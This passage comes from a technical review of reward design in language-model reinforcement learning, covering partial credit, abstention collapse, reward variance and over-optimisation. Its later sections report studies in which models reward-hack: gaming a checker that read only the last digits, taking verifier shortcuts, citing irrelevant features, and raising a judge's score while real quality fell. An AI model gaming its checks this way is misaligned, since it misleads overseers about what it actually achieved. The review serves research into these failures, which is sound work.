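| Verb and alphabet | Low | Learns only the verb constraint | Learns both in about half of runs | Not reported |
| Verb and multiples of 7 | Probably near zero | Learns both | Fails | Not reported |
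| HAS puzzles | None in 128 attempts | Levels off, under 0.01% full passes | Fails | Solves nearly all |
| REGEX puzzles | Small | Not reported | Slow, with setbacks | Faster and steadier |
| PREPEND puzzles | Near zero | No full passes | Not reported | Not reported |

The initial chance of full success explains most of this. If it is so low that training never samples a success, the all-or-nothing reward has nothing to reinforce, and only partial credit can move the policy. If successes are rare but do appear, the all-or-nothing reward can work, while long training on partial credit may make them even rarer. If successes are common, either reward works. The tasks also differ in how much learning one part helps with the rest, so the initial chance alone can't distinguish HAS from PREPEND.

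### A middling reward for giving up

Partial credit in these tasks is a means to full success. Sometimes, though, designers really do want a middling reward, for instance because "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c in between for a safe fallback. If p_S, p_F and p_E are the probabilities of success, fallback and error, the expected reward is

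V = p_S + c·p_F

They find that ordinary policy gradient is very sensitive to c and to the starting policy, and often ends up always falling back.

Whether the fallback attracts probability depends on its advantage, c − V. A little algebra shows that this is positive when

c > p_S / (p_S + p_E)

The right-hand side is the success rate when the model doesn't fall back. If the model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, falling back for a reward of 0.4 currently earns more on average than trying. Training therefore makes the model try less often, even if it could have learned to succeed much more often with practice.

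SafeMaze, a navigation task, fits this condition closely. A small image-processing network must reach a goal on a 15-by-15 grid within 50 steps, which it can always do in principle. Hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error, and reaching a nearby safe square counts as the fallback. At c = 0.1, the RLOO policy stopped using the safe square and made many errors. At c = 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 upwards, it quickly learned to choose the safe square every time. GRPO did the same at c = 0.4, and an entropy bonus didn't fix this for either method.

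Arora and colleagues trace the failure to a vanishing gradient. Their Proposition 1 states that for any of the three outcomes o,

‖∇V‖ ≤ G(1 − p_o)

where G is a constant that depends on the length of the response and on how strongly the parameters can affect each logit. The proof writes the gradient of each outcome's probability as p_o·g_o, where g_o is the average direction that makes responses with that outcome more likely. The three probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. This allows the fallback term to drop out:

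∇V = (1 − c)·p_S·g_S − c·p_E·g_E

When the policy nearly always falls back, p_S and p_E are both tiny, and so is the gradient. Unlike the theorem of Shang and colleagues, this result covers neural networks that generate one token at a time. It explains why a policy that always falls back learns slowly, but it doesn't prove that training will lead a policy to always fall back.

The same collapse occurred in language models. Trained with RLOO and c = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "I don't know" to every mathematics problem in its training set. In a version of Minesweeper where the fallback is to avoid mines without clearing the board, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with RLOO and c = 0.5, made no errors but never won.

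Arora and colleagues trained the same models with a different method and earned more reward than always falling back would. In Minesweeper, their method won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, which works out to an average reward of 0.86, compared with 0.50 for always falling back. On the mathematics problems, it gave 21% correct answers and 58% abstentions, for an average of about 0.44, compared with 0.40. Measured by the reward that RLOO was maximising, the Minesweeper policy was therefore far below what was possible, while the mathematics policy was only slightly below.

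### Replacing the reward with logarithms

The alternative method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c)·log p_S + c·log(1 − p_E)

The gradient of log p_S is g_S, without the factor p_S that weakens the signal from rare successes. Arora and colleagues further assume that the remaining directions don't vanish or cancel out, and prove that the gradient then stays roughly the same size even when the policy nearly always falls back or nearly always errs.

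The logarithmic objective greatly shortens the waiting time. With c = 0.4, a policy that has only success and fallback left and starts with a success probability of 0.0001 needs about 8,300 units of time to reach a success rate of one half using exact gradients of the expected reward, but only about 9 with the logarithmic objective. In practice, training must still sample a success before it can learn from one.

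In the mathematics experiments, each prompt ended with a phrase indicating how cautious the model should be, and each phrase had its own value of c. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base made errors 79.1% of the time with the most optimistic phrase and 8.9% with the most cautious one, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model was therefore abstaining mostly on problems it would have got wrong. In Minesweeper, the fallback reward raised the success rate from 67.4% at c = 0 to 77.4% at c = 0.5. Arora and colleagues suggest that safe play leads to boards that are easier to finish. The fallback reward didn't help at every value of c, since the success rate was 66.0% at c = 0.25.

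The logarithms also change the goal. Suppose that any attempt at a problem succeeds with a fixed probability s. Maximising expected reward means always falling back if s is below c, whereas maximising the logarithmic objective means attempting the problem with probability (1 − c)/(1 − s). At c = 0.8 and s = 0.2, that means attempting it a quarter of the time and making errors in 20% of all cases. This continued guessing makes it possible to discover a better method, but a designer who wants no risky attempts would consider it a drawback.

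Simpler remedies did less well than GracefulRL. One sets the fallback reward at a fraction of the model's current success rate, so that trying always earns more on average than abstaining. On mathematics, this led to the opposite failure, too little abstention. The smaller model had almost stopped abstaining by about step 260. The larger one abstained on roughly 30% of its attempts for a while, then abruptly stopped around step 850. In SafeMaze, both this method and the delightful policy gradient produced useful policies, but GracefulRL succeeded more often and made fewer errors.

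### Rewarding steps towards the answer

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, propose a form of partial credit that keeps full success optimal. They break a reference solution into n reasoning points, such as intermediate results, with the final answer as the last point. A response earns one mark for each point it reaches. If it reaches a later result that makes earlier points unnecessary, it earns the marks for those too, so any route to the correct answer earns all n marks.

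Without this rule, a failed attempt that followed the reference solution for nine of ten points would earn 9, while a correct solution by a different route might earn only 1. With the rule, a response earns n if and only if it reaches the answer. It follows that if some policy can always reach the answer, this reward has the same best policies as a reward for the final answer alone (Proposition 4.1).

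The assumption matters for problems that the model can't reliably solve. Suppose one strategy solves a ten-point problem 30% of the time and earns nothing otherwise, while another always earns eight points in partial credit but never solves it. The first averages three points and the second eight, so training favors the second.

The proposition also does not rule out a stall. Giving half a mark per constraint keeps full compliance optimal too, yet three models still settled on the easier constraint. Progressive point matching can divide a response into segments and credit each segment only with the marks it adds, which may help more. This reinforces a good first half without reinforcing a failed second half, whereas in the IFBench experiment the whole response shared one score.

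Fu and colleagues analyse the signal-to-noise ratio of the sampled gradient, meaning the size of its average relative to its random variation. Suppose a response has n points to reach, and reaches each with probability p once it has reached the points it depends on. With a reward only for the final answer, the ratio shrinks like p^(n/2). With marks for the whole response it shrinks like 1/√n, and with marks for each segment it shrinks no faster than 1/log n. For p = 0.5 and n = 20, ignoring constants, p^(n/2) is about 0.001 and 1/√n is about 0.22. The theorem covers how much training can learn from a limited number of samples, not the stall that occurs even with exact gradients.

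They tested the method with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, which generates arithmetic word problems of adjustable length. The table gives success rates after the same amount of training.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points, for the whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

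On the short problems, which the model could sometimes solve from the start, rewarding the final answer did slightly better than giving marks for each segment. Partial credit did better when success was rarer. This agrees with the constraint and puzzle experiments.

The gains on competition mathematics were smaller and less consistent. After training on the Polaris dataset, the single-attempt success rate on held-out problems was 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for GRPO with a final-answer reward. On the AIME 2025 problems, it was lower than GRPO's, at 53.5% compared with 56.0%.

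A further experiment used problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 attempts. Models trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response did better than models trained with a limit of 8,000 when both were later tested with 16,000. The 8,000-token models tended to guess an answer and stop early. Fu and colleagues suspect that occasional success within the limit encouraged guessing, whereas at 4,000 tokens success was impossible and all the reward came from intermediate points. Training can therefore lead models to guess even when a correct answer would earn the most reward.

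The method also needs a reference solution for every problem. On open-ended reasoning, it relies on another language model to judge which points a response has reached, and mistakes in that judgment can cause further reward errors.

### When to give partial credit

A designer can reasonably try the all-or-nothing reward first if a few batches of responses sampled before training contain several fully correct ones. If several thousand responses contain none, partial credit is probably necessary, at least at first. The designer can switch to the all-or-nothing reward once full successes appear or partial credit stops improving the policy. The best evidence for switching comes from the HAS puzzles, but they are a single family, and no published run has switched rewards on the constraint pairs that stalled.

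In between, the ratio of fully to partly correct responses matters more than either rate alone. In the uneven example, this ratio is 1 to 60. If partly correct responses earn half credit, full compliance would need a ratio of about 1 to 4 to keep up with partial compliance.

Another option is to lower the partial mark. If the verb-only response earns 0.1 instead of 0.5, the probability of full compliance rises from the start, at a rate of 0.00009. A smaller mark is more useful with RLOO than with GRPO, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. In a group without a fully correct response, this rescaling gives a mark of 0.1 exactly the same effect as a mark of 0.5.

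Under any of these schemes, the rate of full success should be plotted separately from the reward. With half marks for meeting one of two constraints, an average reward of 0.5 could mean that every response meets one constraint, or that half meet both and the rest meet neither. Only the second case would provide plenty of full successes to reinforce after a switch to the all-or-nothing reward.

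## Experiments with learned reward models

People usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of preference examples in which it scores the preferred answer highest. Experiments often find only a weak link between this accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with the reward model. Possible reasons include attraction to mediocre outputs and rewards that barely distinguish between likely answers.

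### When all the likely answers score the same

*Reward variance* measures how widely the rewards of a policy's outputs spread around their average:

Var = Σ π(y) (r(y) − V)²

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs. It is therefore low when all the likely outputs score about the same, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

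For a tabular policy, the variance directly limits the gradient. The gradient has one component, π(y)A(y), for each output, and no probability exceeds one, so

‖∇V‖² = Σ π(y)² A(y)² ≤ Σ π(y) A(y)² = Var

With small steps, ‖∇V‖² is also the speed at which the expected reward rises, so the reward can never rise faster than its variance.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar limit for neural networks that write one token at a time:

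‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward, L is the length of the output, and γ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. Making σ a thousand times smaller makes the bound a hundred times smaller. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a policy whose answers are all equally bad gets as weak a signal as one whose answers are all equally good.

Language models rarely give the same output every time, so if training stalls, the model is probably producing many differently worded answers that all earn about the same reward. The variance bound covers this case too.

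Razin and colleagues looked for low reward variance in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance even though their average reward was poor, and reinforcement learning hardly improved the answers to those prompts. Higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and an entropy bonus didn't solve the problem. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, but the low-variance prompts still contribute almost nothing to it.

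Supervised training on good answers before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on just 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Supervised training can raise the probability of a good answer that the model would almost never sample on its own.

### Accurate reward models that slow training down

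In their 2025 paper on reward models, Razin and colleagues turned the gradient bound into a minimum training time. The time until the expected reward has risen by a given amount is at least on the order of

Var₀^(−1/3)

where Var₀ is the initial variance of the proxy reward, averaged over the training prompts. The result applies to the rise in the ground truth reward as well as the proxy. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient can't quickly recover. The guarantee is fairly weak, since a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time only ten times longer.

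For tabular policies, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The accurate model ranks all n outputs correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the likely ones. The inaccurate model scores one good output far above the rest and gets the order of the others wrong. It ranks at most n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs correctly, or 2/n of them, which is 0.2% for 1,000 outputs. Training with it still soon makes the good output dominate, in a time inversely proportional to that output's initial probability.

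The same reasoning shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. If a policy almost never gives the one answer that a reward model scores highly, nearly everything it writes gets the same low score, so it learns slowly. A policy that gives this answer fairly often would learn quickly from the same reward model.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts with RLOO, using ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many prompts had answers from the policy and how many had answers from the dataset. They made a sixth proxy by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained proxies, the compressed one and ArmoRM.

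| Reward used for training | Initial variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

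Training on the squeezed reward raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one proxy even raised it more than training on the ground truth did. Across the six reward models, the gain in ground truth reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because the ground truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell when training used a proxy.

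These correlations can't fully separate the effects of variance and accuracy. The five trained proxies rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so either could explain why some did better. The evidence against relying on accuracy comes from the squeezed reward, which was designed to be slow, and from the ground truth. The ground truth is more convincing because it wasn't designed to have low variance.

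A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model led to the highest ground truth reward depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most during training, but it was inaccurate and the ground truth reward did not rise to match. High variance lets training raise the reward model's score quickly, but whether the ground truth reward also rises depends on the reward model's accuracy.

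Multiplying all rewards by a constant c multiplies the variance by c², but this didn't change the results in preliminary tests. Razin and colleagues suggest that noise may dominate the sampled gradient when variance is low, and that scaling would amplify the noise along with the signal.

### Variance before and during a stall

Shang and colleagues point out that in their theorem the run that stalls starts with the higher variance, so low initial variance does not explain the stall. In the running example, the correct rewards have an initial variance of 0.82, while scoring the mediocre output at −1 lowers it to 0.19. Someone who chose the reward with the higher initial variance would therefore pick the one that leads to a stall.

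With the correct rewards, the variance shrinks as the policy concentrates on the mediocre output. In the earlier corner example, where that output has 99.8% of the probability, the variance is about 0.003. The expected reward therefore can't rise faster than 0.003 per unit of time, and it actually rises at about 0.000006.

With the mediocre output scored at −1, the reward is either 1 or −1, so its variance is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the best output. The variance rises from 0.19 to 1 as p increases to one half, then falls as p increases further.

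Reward variance measured before training can show whether the objective is flat at the start, but not whether training will stall later. Tracking variance during training would help, though variance also falls when training succeeds.

### Thirteen reward models and four language models

The largest test of the theory with learned reward models is also by Shang and colleagues. They trained four language models with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO on just under 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each run made two passes through the prompts, with four answers per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.01. They ran each combination three times and again used ArmoRM as a proxy for the ground truth.

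The reward models chosen for the experiments had a wide range of scores on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark introduced by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The topics include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions.

The table shows the change in ground truth reward for five of the 13 reward models. Accuracy here is how often a reward model agrees with ArmoRM on pairs of UltraFeedback answers.

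| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | OLMo-2-1B-SFT | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 0.796 | 0.238 | 0.362 | 0.213 | 2.179 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64.8 | 0.864 | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | not listed | 0.850 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 39.0 | 0.828 | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
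| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 0.778 | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

RM-Gemma-2B has the lowest benchmark score, yet it led to larger gains than the top-scoring Skywork model on three of the four language models. Part of the reason may be that ArmoRM and the Skywork model score answers differently. When the Skywork model served as the ground truth for Llama-3.2-1B instead, RM-Gemma-2B dropped from third place to twelfth, though the three runs varied a lot. But RM-Gemma-2B also did better on Llama-3.2-3B when a GPT model compared answers from before and after training. The GPT model preferred the trained model's answer 76.9% of the time after training with RM-Gemma-2B and 67.7% after training with the Skywork model.

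Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward gave the largest gain on OLMo-2-1B, but it badly damaged Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The GPT judge agreed with ArmoRM about the damage to Llama-3.2-1B, preferring the trained model to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. With prompts from another dataset, WildChat, the average change was −0.689 with a standard deviation of 0.924, which suggests that the three runs ended very differently. The reward model's accuracy of 0.828 can't be used to predict these results, because it is measured on a fixed set of answers and is the same for every policy.

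### Counting only the errors that could do harm

Shang and colleagues therefore propose a measure that takes the policy into account. Suppose that y⁺ is the preferred answer to a prompt and y⁻ the highest-scoring of the rejected ones. Plain accuracy counts the example as correct if r(y⁻) < r(y⁺). *Harm-aware accuracy* counts it as correct if

r(y⁻) < max{ r(y⁺), V̄ }

where V̄ is the average proxy reward of ten answers sampled from the initial policy. The measure thus forgives a wrong ranking when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, because training would usually not reinforce such an answer anyway.

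For example, suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected one scores 0.4, and the policy's own answers average 0.5. This ranking is an error under plain accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the policy's average were 0.3, it would also be an error under harm-aware accuracy, because training might then reinforce the rejected answer.

Whenever the measure does not penalize an error, the preferred answer also scores below average, so training tends to make it less likely too. This can help if the preferred answer is mediocre, but it does harm if that answer is the best the model could give. Preference labels alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, because they record only which answer is better.

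The next table compares the two measures, using the published gains and accuracies. The rank correlation shows how well each measure orders the 13 reward models by their gain in ground truth reward. Regret is the percentage of the largest possible gain that someone would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on a given measure.

| Language model | Correlation, plain accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, plain accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
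|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Shang and colleagues conclude that harm-aware accuracy usually predicts the outcome better, but stress that its correlation stays below 0.4 and can be negative. The improvement is clear only for the two Llama models, and even there, regret drops to zero because of a single choice, GRM-Llama3.2-3B instead of OffsetBias. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach roughly 0.55 to confidently rule out chance, and none of these do.

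On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures rank all 13 reward models in the same order, so they must predict the outcome equally well. Their values are identical for ten of the reward models and differ by at most 0.004 for the others. This is probably because the language model has not been trained to answer requests, so its own answers score poorly. The UltraFeedback answers then nearly always score above its average, which leaves hardly any errors that the two measures would treat differently.

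Harm-aware accuracy also does not predict when internlm2-1_8b-reward will fail. It is 0.850 on Llama-3.2-1B, where training was disastrous, and 0.854 on OLMo-2-1B, where this reward model did best.

The team also tried giving more weight to examples whose answers the policy is likely to produce. This didn't consistently improve the predictions, even though the theory implies that errors on unlikely answers matter less. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 examples instead of the training prompts made the predictions worse. The correlations were negative for three of the four language models and weakly positive for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Someone choosing a reward model should therefore test it on the prompts that training will use.

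### Whether any of these runs stalled

The 13-model study shows that a reward model that works well for training one policy can make another much worse. This is consistent with the theory of stalling, but also with simpler explanations, such as the reward model scoring one policy's writing style inaccurately. The study measured how much the ground truth reward had changed by the end of training, and did not show that any run had settled on a mediocre kind of answer when a better one was available.

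A small gain could have several causes. The runs used only about 600 updates and a small learning rate, so some policies may still have been improving when training ended. Others may have levelled off because the reward model ranked answers differently from ArmoRM. Low variance from the start could also slow a run without any attraction to mediocre outputs.

The two disasters could be reward hacking, or the policy could have settled on bad answers that the reward model gave middling scores. Distinguishing these would require knowing whether internlm2-1_8b-reward scored other available answers higher than those the policy ended up giving. The disasters don't look like a stall on answers that are mediocre by the ground truth reward, because that reward would then have ended above its starting point.

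The success of harm-aware accuracy on the Llama models does not show that stalls occurred. The measure does not penalize harmless errors or helpful ones, so it could predict outcomes better simply because it leaves out errors that make no difference.

A direct test would need fairly little compute. After training, one could sample several hundred answers per prompt from the initial policy, score them with the proxy, and compare the best with the trained policy's answers. If the trained policy's answers all scored about the same and well below the best samples, and the proxy reward had stopped rising, that would be good evidence of a stall. Swapping in a proxy that gives the favoured kind of answer a low score would then show whether attraction to it had caused the stall.

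### Where accuracy helps and where it fails

A reward model's accuracy matters more when the language model isn't being trained. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer, however close together its scores are. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same language model, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers.

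The pattern was different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all did about equally well. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. In those cases, some of the top-scoring reward models hardly helped.

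The contrast suggests that something about training weakens the link between accuracy and results, but it doesn't show that stalling is the cause. Choosing among 16 answers keeps the model close to its usual behaviour, whereas PPO can move it towards answers that the reward model wasn't trained on and may score very inaccurately.

An earlier study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), made the stronger claim that training with a more accurate reward model can produce a worse language model. The study used PPO to train T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. Each reward model judged relevance, factual accuracy or completeness, and the reward models ranged from nearly untrained to fully trained. On all three criteria, the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models.

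They attribute this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models. Reward variance only partly explains their results. During training, rewards from the best-performing reward model varied more than those from the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less for factual accuracy.

The evidence for an optimal level of accuracy is weak. The independent reward models that judged the results were right only 70% to 78% of the time, hardly more often than the best ones used in training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of language models and one type of reward model. Razin and colleagues make a more modest theoretical claim, that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

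*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows, with larger models, that two reward models of almost equal accuracy can lead to opposite results. It studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on three benchmarks. Qwen3-8B kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but its average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

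The two reward models often chose the correct response for reasons that didn't match the reference explanation. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, this happened in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained with such a reward model may learn to add bullet points rather than to be kinder.

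Lai and colleagues then compared seven reward models and found that plain accuracy correlated with the trained policy's performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. Counting a choice as correct only if the reasons also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. But the weak result for plain accuracy depends heavily on one model, RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, the published scores for the other six models give a correlation of about 0.81 for plain accuracy and about 0.90 for the stricter measure.

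The reward rose steadily with both reward models, even while the policy trained with RRM-32B was getting worse. A stall therefore did not cause the collapse, because the reward stops rising in a stall. The policy was reward hacking, since it kept finding answers that RRM-32B scored higher while its actual performance fell.

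## How stalling differs from measured over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the ground truth reward falls. A stalled policy, by contrast, hasn't optimised the proxy enough. Researchers have measured over-optimisation much more thoroughly than stalling.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

The founding measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the ground truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these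 labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold reward.

They optimised in two ways, with PPO (without a KL penalty) and with best-of-N sampling. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the initial policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed these curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

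The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4.

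| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 0.98 | −0.32 |

The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, eventually in rough proportion to d.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed about the same under reinforcement learning. Lowering β to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20 and raises the gold reward there to 1.79. More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the results, but going over the same ones four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

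Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the gold reward somewhat. Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest-scoring was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts were erratic, though, and among 30,000 answers the highest-scoring was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

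### Measurements since then

The same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold reward, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, which assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

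σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest possible gain from about 2.3σ to 4.2σ. Allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 wouldn't raise that limit any further.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold reward grew almost linearly with √(log M), although log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the KL-regularised optimum. Neither method follows a gradient, so neither can stall. Their law therefore describes how far a proxy can be trusted, but not how long policy gradient takes to reach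 that point.

In recent training runs, the proxy and the ground truth have diverged in several ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, while another language model checked each answer against a list of criteria. With the weak checker GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, but the score from a panel of three stronger models improved much less and levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Performance on the separate benchmark HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with a stronger checker it was still improving at the end of training.

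The true reward may also never rise. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. An imperfect proxy does not always cause a decline, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

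Checkers with fixed rules have the same problem. In Moya, Thornley and Lin's *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found that larger models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, also took shortcuts, avoiding working out the general rule in tasks that asked for one. In their own training experiments, a checker that tested only the rule's results on the given examples produced this behaviour, and a stricter one eliminated it.

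### A run with the true reward in view

Most of these studies estimate the ground truth with a stronger judge or a benchmark. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute it exactly. The model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the program works out which of the request's ten features mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on various flawed rewards, and also scored every answer with the exact reward.

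One flawed reward checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything. In one run, the proxy reward ended at 0.94 on held-out cases while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.87 on average. The flawed reward also did worse than the exact one in all ten replication runs, but the loss was at most 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original set-up.

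Another flawed reward checked only whether the answer stated the right decision. The model could already do that, so the proxy reward reached its maximum almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true reward ended at 0.71. This was not a stall, because no other answer would have earned a higher proxy reward, but the flat curves could easily be mistaken for one. The remedy here is a reward that also checks the reasons.

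### What a training log would show

The table compares over-optimisation with two kinds of stall, one on a mediocre answer and one on a bad answer with a middling proxy score. The last column shows a successful run. The stall entries are inferred from the dynamics described earlier, because nobody has yet published a full log of this kind for a stalled language model.

| | Over-optimisation | Stall on a mediocre answer | Stall on a bad answer with a middling score | Best answer reached |
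|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Keeps rising | Flattens below the best available score | Flattens below the best available score | Flattens at the best available score |
| Ground truth reward | Falls, often after an initial rise | Flattens below the attainable level | Stays low or falls | Flattens near the attainable level |
| Proxy reward variance across samples | Above zero while the proxy rises | Close to zero | Close to zero | Close to zero |
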